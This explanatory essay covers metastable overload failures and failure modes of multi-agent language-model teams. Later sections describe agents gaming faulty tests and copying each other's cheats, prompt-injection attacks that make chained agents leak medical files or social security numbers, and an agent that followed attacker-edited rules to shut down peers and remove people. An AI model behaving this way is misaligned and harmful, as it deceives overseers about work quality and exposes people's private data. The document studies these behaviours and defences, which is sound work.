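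Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests per second and normally receives 700. It processes them in order of arrival. A client that gets no answer within two seconds abandons the request and retries, up to twice. The client may be a phone app, a payment system or a language-model agent.

A surge now raises the load to 1,500 requests per second. If it lasts three seconds, 1,500 requests pile up. New requests wait about a second and a half, and no client gives up. Once the load returns to normal, the server clears the backlog in five seconds.

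If the surge lasts ten seconds, the backlog passes 2,000 after the first four, so new requests wait more than two seconds. Clients start to time out and resend their requests. The server is not notified of the timeouts, so it keeps processing the old requests in order. It runs at full capacity, but clients have stopped waiting for the answers it produces.

When the surge ends, clients again have 700 new requests per second, but they now try each one three times. The server therefore receives 2,100 attempts per second, more than twice what it can handle, and the backlog grows. Without retries, the same surge would have left a backlog of 5,000 requests, which the server would have cleared in about 17 seconds.

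To escape, the operator has to bring total demand below 1,000. As long as every request times out and leads to three attempts, that means cutting new requests to below about 333 per second. In general, if clients retry $k$ times and the capacity is $C$, the service can recover by itself only when the normal load is below

$$\frac{C}{1+k}$$

Once the backlog is short enough for answers to arrive within two seconds, the retries stop and the load can safely return to 700 requests per second. The same server can therefore work normally or be useless at that load, depending on what happened to it earlier.

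*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) gave such events their current name. In a metastable failure, an overload keeps itself going after the event that triggered it has passed. Drawing on years of experience running large systems, Bronson and colleagues describe these failures as much easier to explain afterwards than to predict, because nothing in a system's past points to them. In the example, a year of running at 700 requests per second without a problem would not reveal that the server cannot recover from a ten-second surge.

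Brooker (2021), an engineer who writes about large distributed systems, recommended the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research had long known of such problems. The router example supports his criticism, but a shared name helped people recognise the same pattern in incidents that had looked unrelated.

A year later, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports for this pattern (*Metastable Failures in the Wild*, 2022). They identified 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, 21 from the reports and one from inside Twitter. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, had suffered 15 major outages in a decade, and at least four were metastable failures. One of these, in December 2021, lasted over nine hours and disrupted airlines, payment systems and household appliances.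 The failures with a known duration most often lasted between four and ten hours, and the longest lasted more than three days.

Retries sustained more than half of the failures. An engineer's mistake or a hidden bug triggered about 45% of them, and a surge in load triggered about 35%. Engineers shed load directly in over 55% of cases, for example by rejecting requests, and sometimes restarted servers to empty their queues.

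These figures come from incidents serious enough for a public report, so they don't show how often systems fail this way and recover without one. Some reports were also vague, so Huang and colleagues had to use their judgement and marked several cases as only plausible. The collection is still good evidence that the mechanism causes severe outages at well-run companies.

Effects other than retries can also sustain a failure. Both the trigger and the effect that sustains the failure can reduce capacity instead of adding load. The trigger might be the failure of a rack of machines, for example. At Twitter, the overload made servers spend more of their time on garbage collection, the routine work of freeing memory that a program no longer needs. That left less time for requests, which made the overload worse.

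Operators could avoid the danger by keeping the normal load below the level from which a system always recovers. In the example, a service with 700 requests per second would then need capacity for more than 2,100, about three times what it uses on an ordinary day, and few operators would pay for that. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can answer 300 requests per second. With a cache, a fast store of recent answers that handles 90% of requests, the service can take 3,000. If the cache fails at that load, the database suddenly receives ten times what it can handle. Charapko (2024), a co-author of both papers, tells engineers in a set of slides that running systems in this vulnerable condition is acceptable, provided they understand their workloads, design against triggers and protect the weakest components.

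### Breaking the cycle

Limiting the length of the queue is a defence that uses fewer resources. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues simulated a small server that could handle 10 requests per second and normally received 5. Clients gave up after five seconds and retried up to five times. A surge then raised the load to 15 requests per second for ten minutes. The server recovered when the queue could hold only 35 requests, but with room for 150 it had still not recovered half an hour after the surge ended.

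The difference comes from how long requests wait in a full queue. At 10 requests per second, a request joining a full queue of 150 waits 15 seconds, three times as long as clients will wait. With a full queue of 35, the wait is 3.5 seconds, so every request that gets into the queue can still receive a useful answer. The shorter queue turns more clients away during the surge, so it may look worse in an ordinary test. Isaacs and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon Web Services, reproduced the failure on Amazon's infrastructure, using a stand-in server that only waited and did no real work. The latencies broadly matched the simulation, although retries made up a 20% larger fraction of the requests.

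To work out which systems are vulnerable to metastable failure, *Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) compares two copies of a system, one fresh and one that has just been through a trigger. The second copy is in a metastable state if there is some endless sequence of inputs on which the two copies never stop producing different outputs. In one example, a server handles three requests per round, and clients begin to resend when more than four are waiting. The server recovers from a burst of eight requests, but after a burst of ten it serves three requests and receives three repeats in every round, forever, even if clients send nothing new.

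They also prove that a system in their model can be metastable only if it contains a feedback loop. Without one, the output depends only on a limited number of recent inputs, so the effect of any trigger eventually disappears. A loop alone does not make a system metastable. An ordinary queue contains one, because requests left over from one round remain in the next, but the queue drains when the load falls.

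*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the dangerous kind of loop more exactly. Each component has a goal and moves towards it when its surroundings allow. For example, a server works through its queue and a client gets its requests answered. The components can help one another to settle, but they also form a cycle in which each can push the next away from its goal. The client's retries lengthen the server's queue, and the server, busy with old retries, fails to answer the client's new requests. A metastable failure requires such a cycle, but the cycle does not make failure inevitable, because the outcome depends on the order of events.

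On this view, shedding load treats a symptom. In the example with 700 requests per second, a server that can distinguish retries from new requests could handle the new ones first. It could answer all 700 immediately and still clear 300 requests per second from the backlog. Clients would get their answers in time and stop sending new retries, so the service would recover without rejecting any requests. Alternatively, each client could wait longer before every further attempt, but some users would then wait longer for answers.

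Metastable failure does not always look like overload. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe an incident at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users, where a manager program kept a minimum number of servers active. Each active server regularly sent the manager a short message, called a heartbeat, to show that it was working. If a server's heartbeats stopped, the manager put it to sleep and woke another, which is a sensible way to replace a crashed server.

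After several servers crashed, the remaining ones became so busy that they missed heartbeats, and the manager treated them as crashed too. It put them to sleep, which took effect immediately, and woke replacements, which took much longer. This left even fewer servers to carry the load, and those missed heartbeats as well. When the replacements woke, they were also overloaded. The number of active servers kept swinging up and down even after the crashed servers had recovered.

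As in the status page problem, the cause is a delay, but here the delay is in acting on information rather than receiving it. The proposed repair changes only the timing. The manager wakes a replacement first, then holds back the order to sleep for longer than a server's waking time plus the time the manager waits before counting a heartbeat as missed. If waking takes 60 seconds and the manager waits 10, it should hold the order back for more than 70 seconds. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that the redesigned manager always recovers, without requiring anyone to know beforehand that busy servers miss heartbeats. But the proof uses a simplified model in which the overload ends as soon as enough servers are active, whereas real servers may take a while to catch up.

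The repair also depends on knowing which components are connected. In another incident they recount, the air conditioning failed and a server's processor overheated. One program put the server to sleep to cool it. Another, which distributed work, treated the sleeping server as idle and sent it more, which kept it hot. The two programs affected each other through the server's temperature, which designers rarely include in their models.

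## Degraded service in teams of language-model agents

Language-model agents can overload a shared resource just as older programs do. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents built on the company's Claude models had to get jobs accepted by a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents soon started background programs that requested a place 30 times per second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Such problems also occur in live products. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) mentions a catalogue of 63 documented production incidents, including runaway loops and unlimited retries.

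A team of language-model agents can degrade a service even when every server is working normally. The agents may repeat one another's work, continue after the job is done, lose facts when handing work over, agree too early or build on one another's mistakes. Only some of this degradation is emergent, and an engineer can calculate the rest before building the team.

### Losses that follow from the parts

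Suppose an insurance company divides the handling of a claim into eight steps, with one agent for each, and each agent gets its step right 97% of the time when its input is correct. If the mistakes are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that all eight steps go right is

$$0.97^8 \approx 0.78$$

When a team of agents processes a claim in eight steps, each with 97% reliability, more than one claim in five goes wrong. This failure rate might surprise managers who had seen only the 97% figure, but it is not emergent, because anyone who had tested the agents one at a time could have predicted it. A single agent that did all eight steps with the same reliability would get just as many claims wrong.

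The prediction is a useful baseline. If the team handles only 65% of claims correctly, something in how the agents interact is lowering accuracy by another 13 percentage points. For example, an agent that is 97% reliable on tidy forms may do worse on the rambling summaries written by the agent before it. The team could also beat the baseline if later agents notice earlier mistakes.

Voting works in the other direction. Suppose five agents answer the same question, each is right 80% of the time, and the team adopts the majority's answer. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

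$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.8^k\,0.2^{5-k} \approx 0.94$$

But if all five make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and the company has paid five times for one agent's answer. Most teams fall somewhere in between. Statisticians have a standard formula for how many independent estimates a group of $N$ correlated ones is worth when somebody averages them, and it gives a rough guide to votes as well:

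$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between any two agents' errors. With $\rho = 0.5$, five agents are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones and thirty agents to about 1.9, and adding more agents never raises this above two.

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, even without communicating, because they have the same training. An engineer can detect this before deployment by asking each copy the same questions separately and comparing the answers. The degradation is emergent when the agents' answers become more similar because the agents read each other's answers.

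### Agreeing too early

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) is named after the finding that people pull less hard on a rope as their group gets bigger. It studies teams of 2 to 30 agents that answered questions, read their teammates' answers and revised their own. Discussion helped the individual agents: between the first round and the third, more answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong, at every team size and on every task. But it drew the team towards a single answer, so the final votes were far from independent. The effective number of agents was no higher than in a comparison group whose members revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

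Agreement among agents does the most harm when the one agent that disagrees has the deciding fact. Anthropic tested this with a design called a hidden profile, which psychologists have long used on people. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four favoured the worse option. The facts that showed the other option was better were scattered among them, so each agent had to contribute what only it knew. The agents held a discussion and then voted.

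Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose the better option in about 85% of 400 trials, while groups of the other Claude models did so in only 17% to 36%. A single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time. The groups had the same facts among their members, but did worse because agents never shared some of them, or mentioned them and then dropped them once the others seemed to agree.

Telling the agents to trust a dissenting colleague more would not be a safe fix. In a companion experiment, an agent used reports from four scouts to make decisions such as which route to take. One scout sometimes gave false information, and the weaker models erred by trusting the reports too much. An agent needs to give weight to a lone witness with good evidence and discount a source that others have contradicted, and no general level of trust achieves both.

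A mistaken claim can also look more certain as agents pass it on. One agent might write that a policy "probably covers flood damage, though the annex would not open". The next agent summarises this as "the policy covers flood damage", and the third approves the payment. Neither later agent has invented anything, but the second has left out the first agent's doubt. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar case among teams that produced probability estimates. The later agents in a chain gave a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. In another case from the paper, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view.

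A checking agent at each handover would catch some of these errors, but checking takes time and money, and a checker that is a copy of the agent it checks may miss the same errors. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, suggest varying the amount of checking with the risk, so that routine work passes quickly and uncertain or critical work gets more scrutiny.

### Repeated work and lost context

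Providers of language models usually charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Long exchanges are expensive because a model generally receives the whole conversation again at every turn. If each message adds 500 tokens, the models process about 27,500 tokens in total over 10 messages and about 2.5 million over 100. Ten times as many messages therefore cost roughly ninety times as much. Providers often discount repeated text, which partly offsets the increase.

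Teams have particular trouble stopping because each agent may treat the decision to stop as another agent's job. For example, sorting and assessing agents can keep returning an unclear claim to each other, and customer-service agents can escalate a case back and forth.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes such problems that the company had encountered in a product by June 2025. When a user asks a question, a lead agent plans the research and starts subagents that search the web in parallel. Each subagent works with its own instructions and accumulated text, then reports to the lead agent, which writes the answer or orders more research.

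Early versions of one multi-agent research system started 50 subagents for simple questions and searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, and their agents distracted one another with too many updates. Vague instructions led to duplicated work. When the lead agent asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Either of the two duplicate searches would have been useful alone, so testing a single subagent would not have revealed the waste.

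Most of the repairs were changes to instructions. The lead agent now has to give every subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on sources and clear limits on its task. It is also told to use one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research. To stop facts from getting lost as they pass through the lead agent, subagents can save their work in files and send a reference instead of a summary. Recording every step in production let the engineers see why agents had missed information that users thought was obvious.

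The lead agent still waited for every subagent in a batch to finish, so one slow search could delay the whole answer. Agents used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. Anthropic concluded that such a team makes sense only for tasks valuable enough to justify its cost. On the company's internal research tests, a team led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Anthropic does not report how often each failure occurred, and it was describing its own product, but it had little reason to invent failures that made the product look bad.

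For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six expert annotators studied records of seven popular multi-agent frameworks working on more than 200 tasks. The researchers later expanded the collection to 1,642 traces, each a full record of one run. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. The annotators identified 14 kinds of failure in three categories. According to figures from the smaller collection quoted in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*, about 42% of failures came from how people had specified the task, the roles or the system, 37% from misalignment between agents and 21% from poor checking of the result. The most common single failure, about a sixth of the total, was repeating steps that the agents had already completed.

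These shares do not measure emergence, because they include failures that an agent could produce alone, such as repeating steps it has already finished. The category for misalignment between agents also includes cases where one agent's action did not match its own stated reasoning. The emergent share is therefore probably well below what the phrase "multi-agent failure" suggests. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a more recent classification, allows several labels for each failure because the causes interact. It covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it cannot show how often the same lapses occur in discussions that reach the right one.

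Cemri and colleagues also tried repairing the teams, with improvements of 9.4% and 15.6%, but many failures remained. The study used GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama, and much stronger models have since overtaken all of them. The kinds of failure may well persist, but the rates are a poor guide to how often a team built in late 2026 would fail.

### When one agent does better

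Anthropic's team of agents had an advantage over the single agent because it could use more tokens. The company found that the number of tokens used alone explained 80% of the variation in results on one test of web research. A fairer test of teamwork gives a single agent and a team the same token limit.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did this for 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six sets of tasks that required many steps and the use of tools. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

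| Structure | How the agents communicate | Tasks completed | Turns per task | Extra-work factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | not at all | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | not at all; a program joins their outputs together | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | all with all, in rounds of debate | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | only with an orchestrator | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
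| Hybrid | with an orchestrator and some colleagues | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The last column, which Kim and colleagues call error amplification, estimates how much additional computation coordination failures cause, based on the length of the records. It does not mean that independent teams make 17 times as many mistakes as the single agent. Those teams failed on 63% of tasks and the single agent on 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. Once the analysis accounted for other features of the teams, this estimate did not significantly predict success.

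The averages hide very large differences between tasks. In financial analysis, centralised teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. Three agents could separately study news and regulation, company filings, and the effects on operations, with little need for one another's results, before the orchestrator combined their work.

In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe and placed six blocks. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, which took only a moment, and another to check the inventory, which every agent could see. Only the third agent's work was necessary. Because the token budget was fixed, the messages about dividing the work used up tokens that the agents needed for the plan.

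Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent can complete about 45% of the tasks in a set on its own. When a single agent already does well, extra agents have less to improve, but the overhead of coordinating them remains. The rule matched the results in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set in software engineering and command-line work. But the evidence for the term in their statistical model that produces the threshold is only suggestive after correction for the number of terms tested, so 45% is a rough guide. Two of the six task sets also had only 20 tasks each.

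*PACE* (2026) summarises several comparisons from that year which also found that much of the apparent advantage of teams comes from larger token budgets. In one, Ferreira and colleagues ran 23 models 5,500 times and found that debate between agents often did no better than a majority vote when both could generate the same amount of text. In another, reaching a consensus took 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as letting one agent correct itself, and was no more accurate.

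A better channel between agents can change how a team performs. In *AgentFugue* (2026), agents working on long research tasks shared a hub through which each could build on the others' partial work. As the team grew from one agent to eight, each agent made fewer searches and opened fewer pages. The quality of each agent's work rose until the team had about five agents, and the agents still followed different paths. Agents can share findings without all thinking alike, provided they can use each other's material without also adopting each other's conclusions.

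### Work that looks finished

A team may also reach its target by lowering the standard of the work. Software developers often accept new code automatically when it passes a set of tests. An agent can exploit a flaw in the tests, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents pick up this habit from one another. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

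The agents received programming problems in which one test had a wrong answer. For example, the correct result for some input might be 8, while the test accepts only 7. Correct code returns 8 and fails. An agent can cheat by adding a line that returns 7 for exactly that input, which passes the test but makes the program worse. The agents had instructions not to do this and to report any task they could not complete as specified. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone.

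Vaid then placed agents in teams of 4 and 16. Before submitting, each agent could open a shared record of its teammates' code from the previous round, which showed whether the automatic check had accepted each submission. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Not all the cheating in the teams was emergent. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, stating that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Single agents that received the same sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases. A test of one agent could therefore have revealed this part of the problem, if the testers had used the team's exact instructions. Such a test could not have revealed the spread of cheating from agent to agent, because a single agent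 has no other agent's work to copy.

Rejecting the bad code only partly discouraged further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. The rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it cheated anyway. Agents copied far more often when the record listed a cheat as accepted. But honest code always failed the faulty test, so a struggling agent could learn how to pass it even from a rejected cheat.

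The effect of a warning also depended on its timing. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test in the team's chat and the cheat had no label, 20% of agents cheated. When the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite the same warning. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

Cheating also spread in larger groups, but more slowly. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. Where the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, while the others cheated in 2%. Warnings from honest agents kept the final share to 12%. The habit did not always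 last, as none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

In most of these experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The results show how quickly a cheat can spread once it appears, but not how often one appears in a company's codebase. They also show that a count of accepted submissions is a poor measure of service, because it looks excellent even when nearly every agent in a team cheats. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it also passes tests that the agents cannot see.

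### Would better models remove these losses?

There is good evidence that stronger models would remove some of these failures. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. In Anthropic's hidden-profile experiment, the jump to about 85% came with a stronger model under the same discussion rules. Anthropic also gave agents contradictory orders about the same program. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended with one agent locking the others out or with no settlement.

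Training models to work together may help further. In most teams, developers have taken models trained to work alone and coordinated them through written instructions. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that this will change, and notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all advertised jobs in multi-agent research.

Newer models have improved unevenly at working in teams. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game in a shared codebase, and all the games were bad. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, most of which conflicted or were never completed. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, largely because each agent kept to its own files and rarely worked with the others. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still completed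 most of their changes.

Making agents more capable also does little to make them less alike. When 30 agents running the same model started on the game together, 18 of them created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". A stronger model might choose a better name, but its copies could still all choose the same one. Using several different models would add variety, but some of them would be weaker. Cemri and colleagues conjectured in 2025 that better models alone would not be enough, and they consider the design of the team important in its own right.

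The predictable losses return as jobs get longer. If better models raise the reliability of each step from 97% to 99.5%, an eight-step job succeeds 96% of the time instead of 78%. But people tend to give more capable agents larger jobs, and at 99.5% per step, a 100-step job succeeds only 61% of the time unless something catches the mistakes.

Better models also weaken the case for using a team, since a single agent may now manage a job that once needed five. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) advises developers to start with the simplest arrangement that could work, and reports that some have chosen designs because they sounded sophisticated. A company that kept its old team of agents after upgrading the model could be paying for coordination it no longer needs, and would have to run one agent on the same work to find out.

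## Security vulnerabilities that no single agent contains

A company may use several agents where one could do the whole job, because separate agents can have separate permissions. If an outsider tricks the agent that reads incoming mail, the harm should be limited to what that agent is permitted to do. This protection fails if an agent can get another agent to do something the first lacks permission to do, which is often possible when agents exchange messages.

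### Two permissions that combine

Suppose the insurance company runs a records agent, which can read claimants' medical files but cannot send anything outside the company, and a mail agent, which can write to any address but cannot open the files. An orchestrator passes requests and answers between them. A security reviewer who examined either agent alone would find no way for it to leak a file.

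An outsider then submits a claim form containing an instruction to forward the medical file to an outside address. This is prompt injection, in which text that an agent should treat as data changes what the agent does. When an employee asks for a summary of the claim, the records agent reads the form and the file and returns the contents of both, including the instruction, to the orchestrator. The orchestrator passes them to the mail agent, which sends the medical file outside the company, even though every agent has stayed within its permissions. The same leak could happen without an attacker if the orchestrator instructed the mail agent to send a garage "everything we have" on a claim.

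An engineer can look for such leaks by drawing an arrow from one agent to another whenever the second receives text from the first. The system can leak if any path of arrows leads from an agent that can read private data to one that can write to outsiders. Here the path is two arrows long. Adding a connection can matter more than adding an agent. If ten agents that read private data all exchange messages with each other, and ten agents that write to outsiders do the same, a single arrow from the first group to the second creates a path between all 100 pairs of reader and writer.

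Cutting every path would also stop the company from writing to its customers. A rule on information flow is more precise. Each document carries a label listing who may receive it, and anything an agent produces may go only to recipients that appear on the labels of all its inputs:

$$\text{allowed}(\text{output}) = \bigcap_{i} \text{allowed}(\text{input}_i)$$

If a medical file may go only to the claimant and the claims staff, while a repair invoice may also go to the garage, then a summary of both may go only to the claimant and the claims staff. Before any message goes out, ordinary software checks its address against the permitted recipients on the label, so it would block a message to the outsider. This works even if every model follows the planted instruction, because no model takes part in the check.

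The drawback is that restrictions accumulate. A language model works from everything in its context, and nobody can reliably tell which sentence of its output came from which document, so the safe choice is to apply the labels of all those documents to everything it writes. A mail agent that has received one medical summary can then no longer write to a garage about a car repair unless it starts again with an empty context or an employee approves the message.

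### The leak in a test and in a product

Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a very similar system in *OMNI-LEAK*. An orchestrator delegated work to one agent that searched a staff database and another that sent emails. The database agent could see a private table of social security numbers only when the person asking had permission. The attacker lacked that permission but could put text in a public table. When an employee with permission asked something harmless, such as which department a colleague worked in, the database agent could come across the planted text, fetch the numbers and prompt the orchestrator to have the email agent send them to the attacker.

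The team tested five models on 3,000 attacked requests each. GPT-4.1-mini leaked the numbers about once every four to nine requests, depending on the size of the database and whether the attacker knew its layout. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked them less often, o4-mini leaked them once, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did.

Using a stronger model as the orchestrator gave little protection. With Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini in the other agents, the system leaked about once in every 6 to 16 requests. GPT-4.1-mini had paraphrased the planted text, which removed signs that might have led the orchestrator to detect it.

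In another variant, the attacker tried to get the private data copied into the public table. Sonnet 4 never did this as a lone database agent, but with an orchestrator between it and the user, it did so in between 1 in 500 and 1 in 78 requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked slightly less often with the orchestrator than without it. Tests of one agent therefore did not predict whether the full system would leak more or less often.

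Stronger models have since replaced all five, and they may resist better. But even a low leak rate matters in a busy system. Naik and colleagues calculate that at one leak per 500 requests, a company of 100 people could lose data within five days, assuming each person makes one request a day that encounters the planted text.

AppOmni, a security company, found a related weakness in Now Assist, ServiceNow's commercial agent product. By default, agents deployed to the same channel joined one team and could find and recruit each other. AppOmni reports that its researcher Aaron Costello created a user account that could open support tickets but not read other people's. When an administrator ran an agent that only sorted tickets, text in a ticket from that account led the agent to recruit a more powerful one, which copied a confidential ticket into a ticket the account could read. ServiceNow's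 protection against prompt injection was turned on throughout.

ServiceNow told Costello that its agents were behaving as intended, and it clarified its documentation. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI". He recommended putting agents with different tasks in separate teams and requiring a person's approval before an agent changes records or sends mail. AppOmni sells a monitoring product for such problems, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but most of the fixes it lists are changes to settings.

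### Confused deputies and delegated trust

A confused deputy is a trusted program that misuses its authority on behalf of somebody who lacks it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem using a set $R$ of permitted pairs, each consisting of a party and a resource it may use. A deputy is confused when it uses a resource for a user even though

$$(\text{user}, \text{resource}) \notin R \quad\text{and}\quad (\text{agent}, \text{resource}) \in R$$

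An employee with no access to the personnel database could learn everyone's salary by asking an agent that has access for administrative work. The obvious fix is to check the user's permissions instead of the agent's.

That repair would not have stopped either of the leaks above. In both, a privileged user made the request and would have passed the check. The outsider who wrote the planted text never made a request, so no check applied to them. By default, Now Assist already ran its agents with the privileges of whoever had started the conversation.

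Authority can also grow as agents pass work to one another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who authorises an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message, from a stranger, contains a request for a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user gave permission only to read. The finance agent has valid credentials, so the payment goes through. The payment service can verify which agent is calling, but it has no way to detect that the stranger's email prompted the call.

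Reid and colleagues consider language-model agents especially prone to this, because developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them. One response is to take that judgement away from the model. In *DelegateGuard* (2026), trusted software turns the user's request into a grant that covers the purpose, the data, the permitted operations and destinations, and how many times agents may delegate further. Each delegation can narrow the grant but never widen it. In its simplest form, if $G_0$ is the user's grant and $P_k$ is the set of permissions held by the $k$-th agent in the chain, that agent may use at most

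$$G_k = G_{k-1} \cap P_k$$

In the invoice example, the user granted "read" and the finance agent holds "read" and "pay". The intersection is "read", so the payment fails. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) adds that every step should carry cryptographic evidence linking it to a person's original grant. The payment service could then check the whole chain.

Permissions may also change during a long task. Reid and colleagues point out that withdrawing a permission has to interrupt agents already working, since a check made at the start of the task will be out of date. They also warn of orphaned agents, which keep running after an operator stops the agent that supervised them.

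### Private facts from harmless answers

Labels protect each piece of information separately, but some secrets can be worked out only by combining pieces. Suppose the insurance company's agents will state the total medical claims of any group of ten or more people. An employer asks one agent for the total for its 12-person office and gets £31,400. It asks another agent for the total for the 11 people other than Priya and gets £22,900. Both answers follow the rule, but the employer can subtract one from the other to learn that Priya's claims total £8,500.

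*Security of Multi-Agent Cyber-Physical Systems* (Owoputi and Ray, 2022) describes related "probing attacks" on older systems, in which an adversary extracts an agent's confidential knowledge by querying it and evaluating the results. A single agent is also vulnerable, but it could record the first question and refuse the second. When two agents share the work, neither receives both questions. The company must either keep a common record of what it has told each customer or add enough random error to the totals to hide any one person's data. With a common record, whether an agent may answer depends on what the other agents have already answered.

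### Poisoned memory and a live trial

Many agents keep notes in files so they can continue a task later. If an outsider edits one of these files, the change outlasts any one conversation and can affect every agent that reads the file.

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) observed this in a live trial, described in *Agents of Chaos*. They gave each agent its own virtual machine, an email account and persistent memory, let it run commands, and connected it to people and other agents through the chat service Discord. Four of the six main agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them. The trial aimed to find examples of failure, so it gives no failure rates.

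One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to keep a link to it in memory. The document was on a website where the researcher could edit it, and the researcher later added new rules. Ash followed them: it tried to get other agents to shut down and removed people from the server. Ash also sent the link to a second agent without being asked. The published account records no harm by the second agent, but the researcher now had a way to reach it.

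The labels in the insurance example track who may receive a document. A defence against poisoned memory also has to track who can change what is stored. A file should have no more authority than the least trusted person who can edit it, so Ash could have used the constitution as information but should not have followed instructions in it.

Shapira and colleagues report eleven case studies and at least ten significant security breaches. Most of the breaches needed only one agent. For example, an agent refused to reveal a social security number but disclosed it when asked for the full email containing it. An agent named Ash accepted a stranger who had taken its owner's display name, but only in a new private channel, where it could not see its earlier suspicions. Tests of a single agent could have found both problems.

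Other failures did depend on interaction between agents. A researcher told two agents to respond to each other, and they kept going for at least nine days, using only about 60,000 tokens. Two other agents received an email whose sender claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor controlled the owner's Discord account. They correctly rejected the email, but they confirmed the owner's identity by asking that same Discord account, so they would have trusted the impostor if the story had been true. Each agent also treated the other's agreement as further support.

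Interaction also protected the agents. One agent noticed that a researcher was making the same suspicious request to it and to another agent. It warned the other agent, which agreed to be more careful. In another test, an agent refused to publish a message designed to recruit other agents to spread false information. The trial's software was unreliable, and people started most of the agents' actions, so the trial provides little evidence about how agents behave when left alone for long periods.

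### Instructions that spread

A harmful instruction can spread if the agents that follow it also pass it on. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) gives a simple threshold:

$$R = k \cdot p$$

Here $k$ is the number of agents that read each message, and $p$ is the chance that a reader both follows the instruction and passes it on. $R$ is therefore the average number of agents that each affected agent goes on to affect. If $p$ is 0.1 and each message reaches five agents, $R$ is 0.5, and the expected total, including the first agent, is

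$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R} = 2$$

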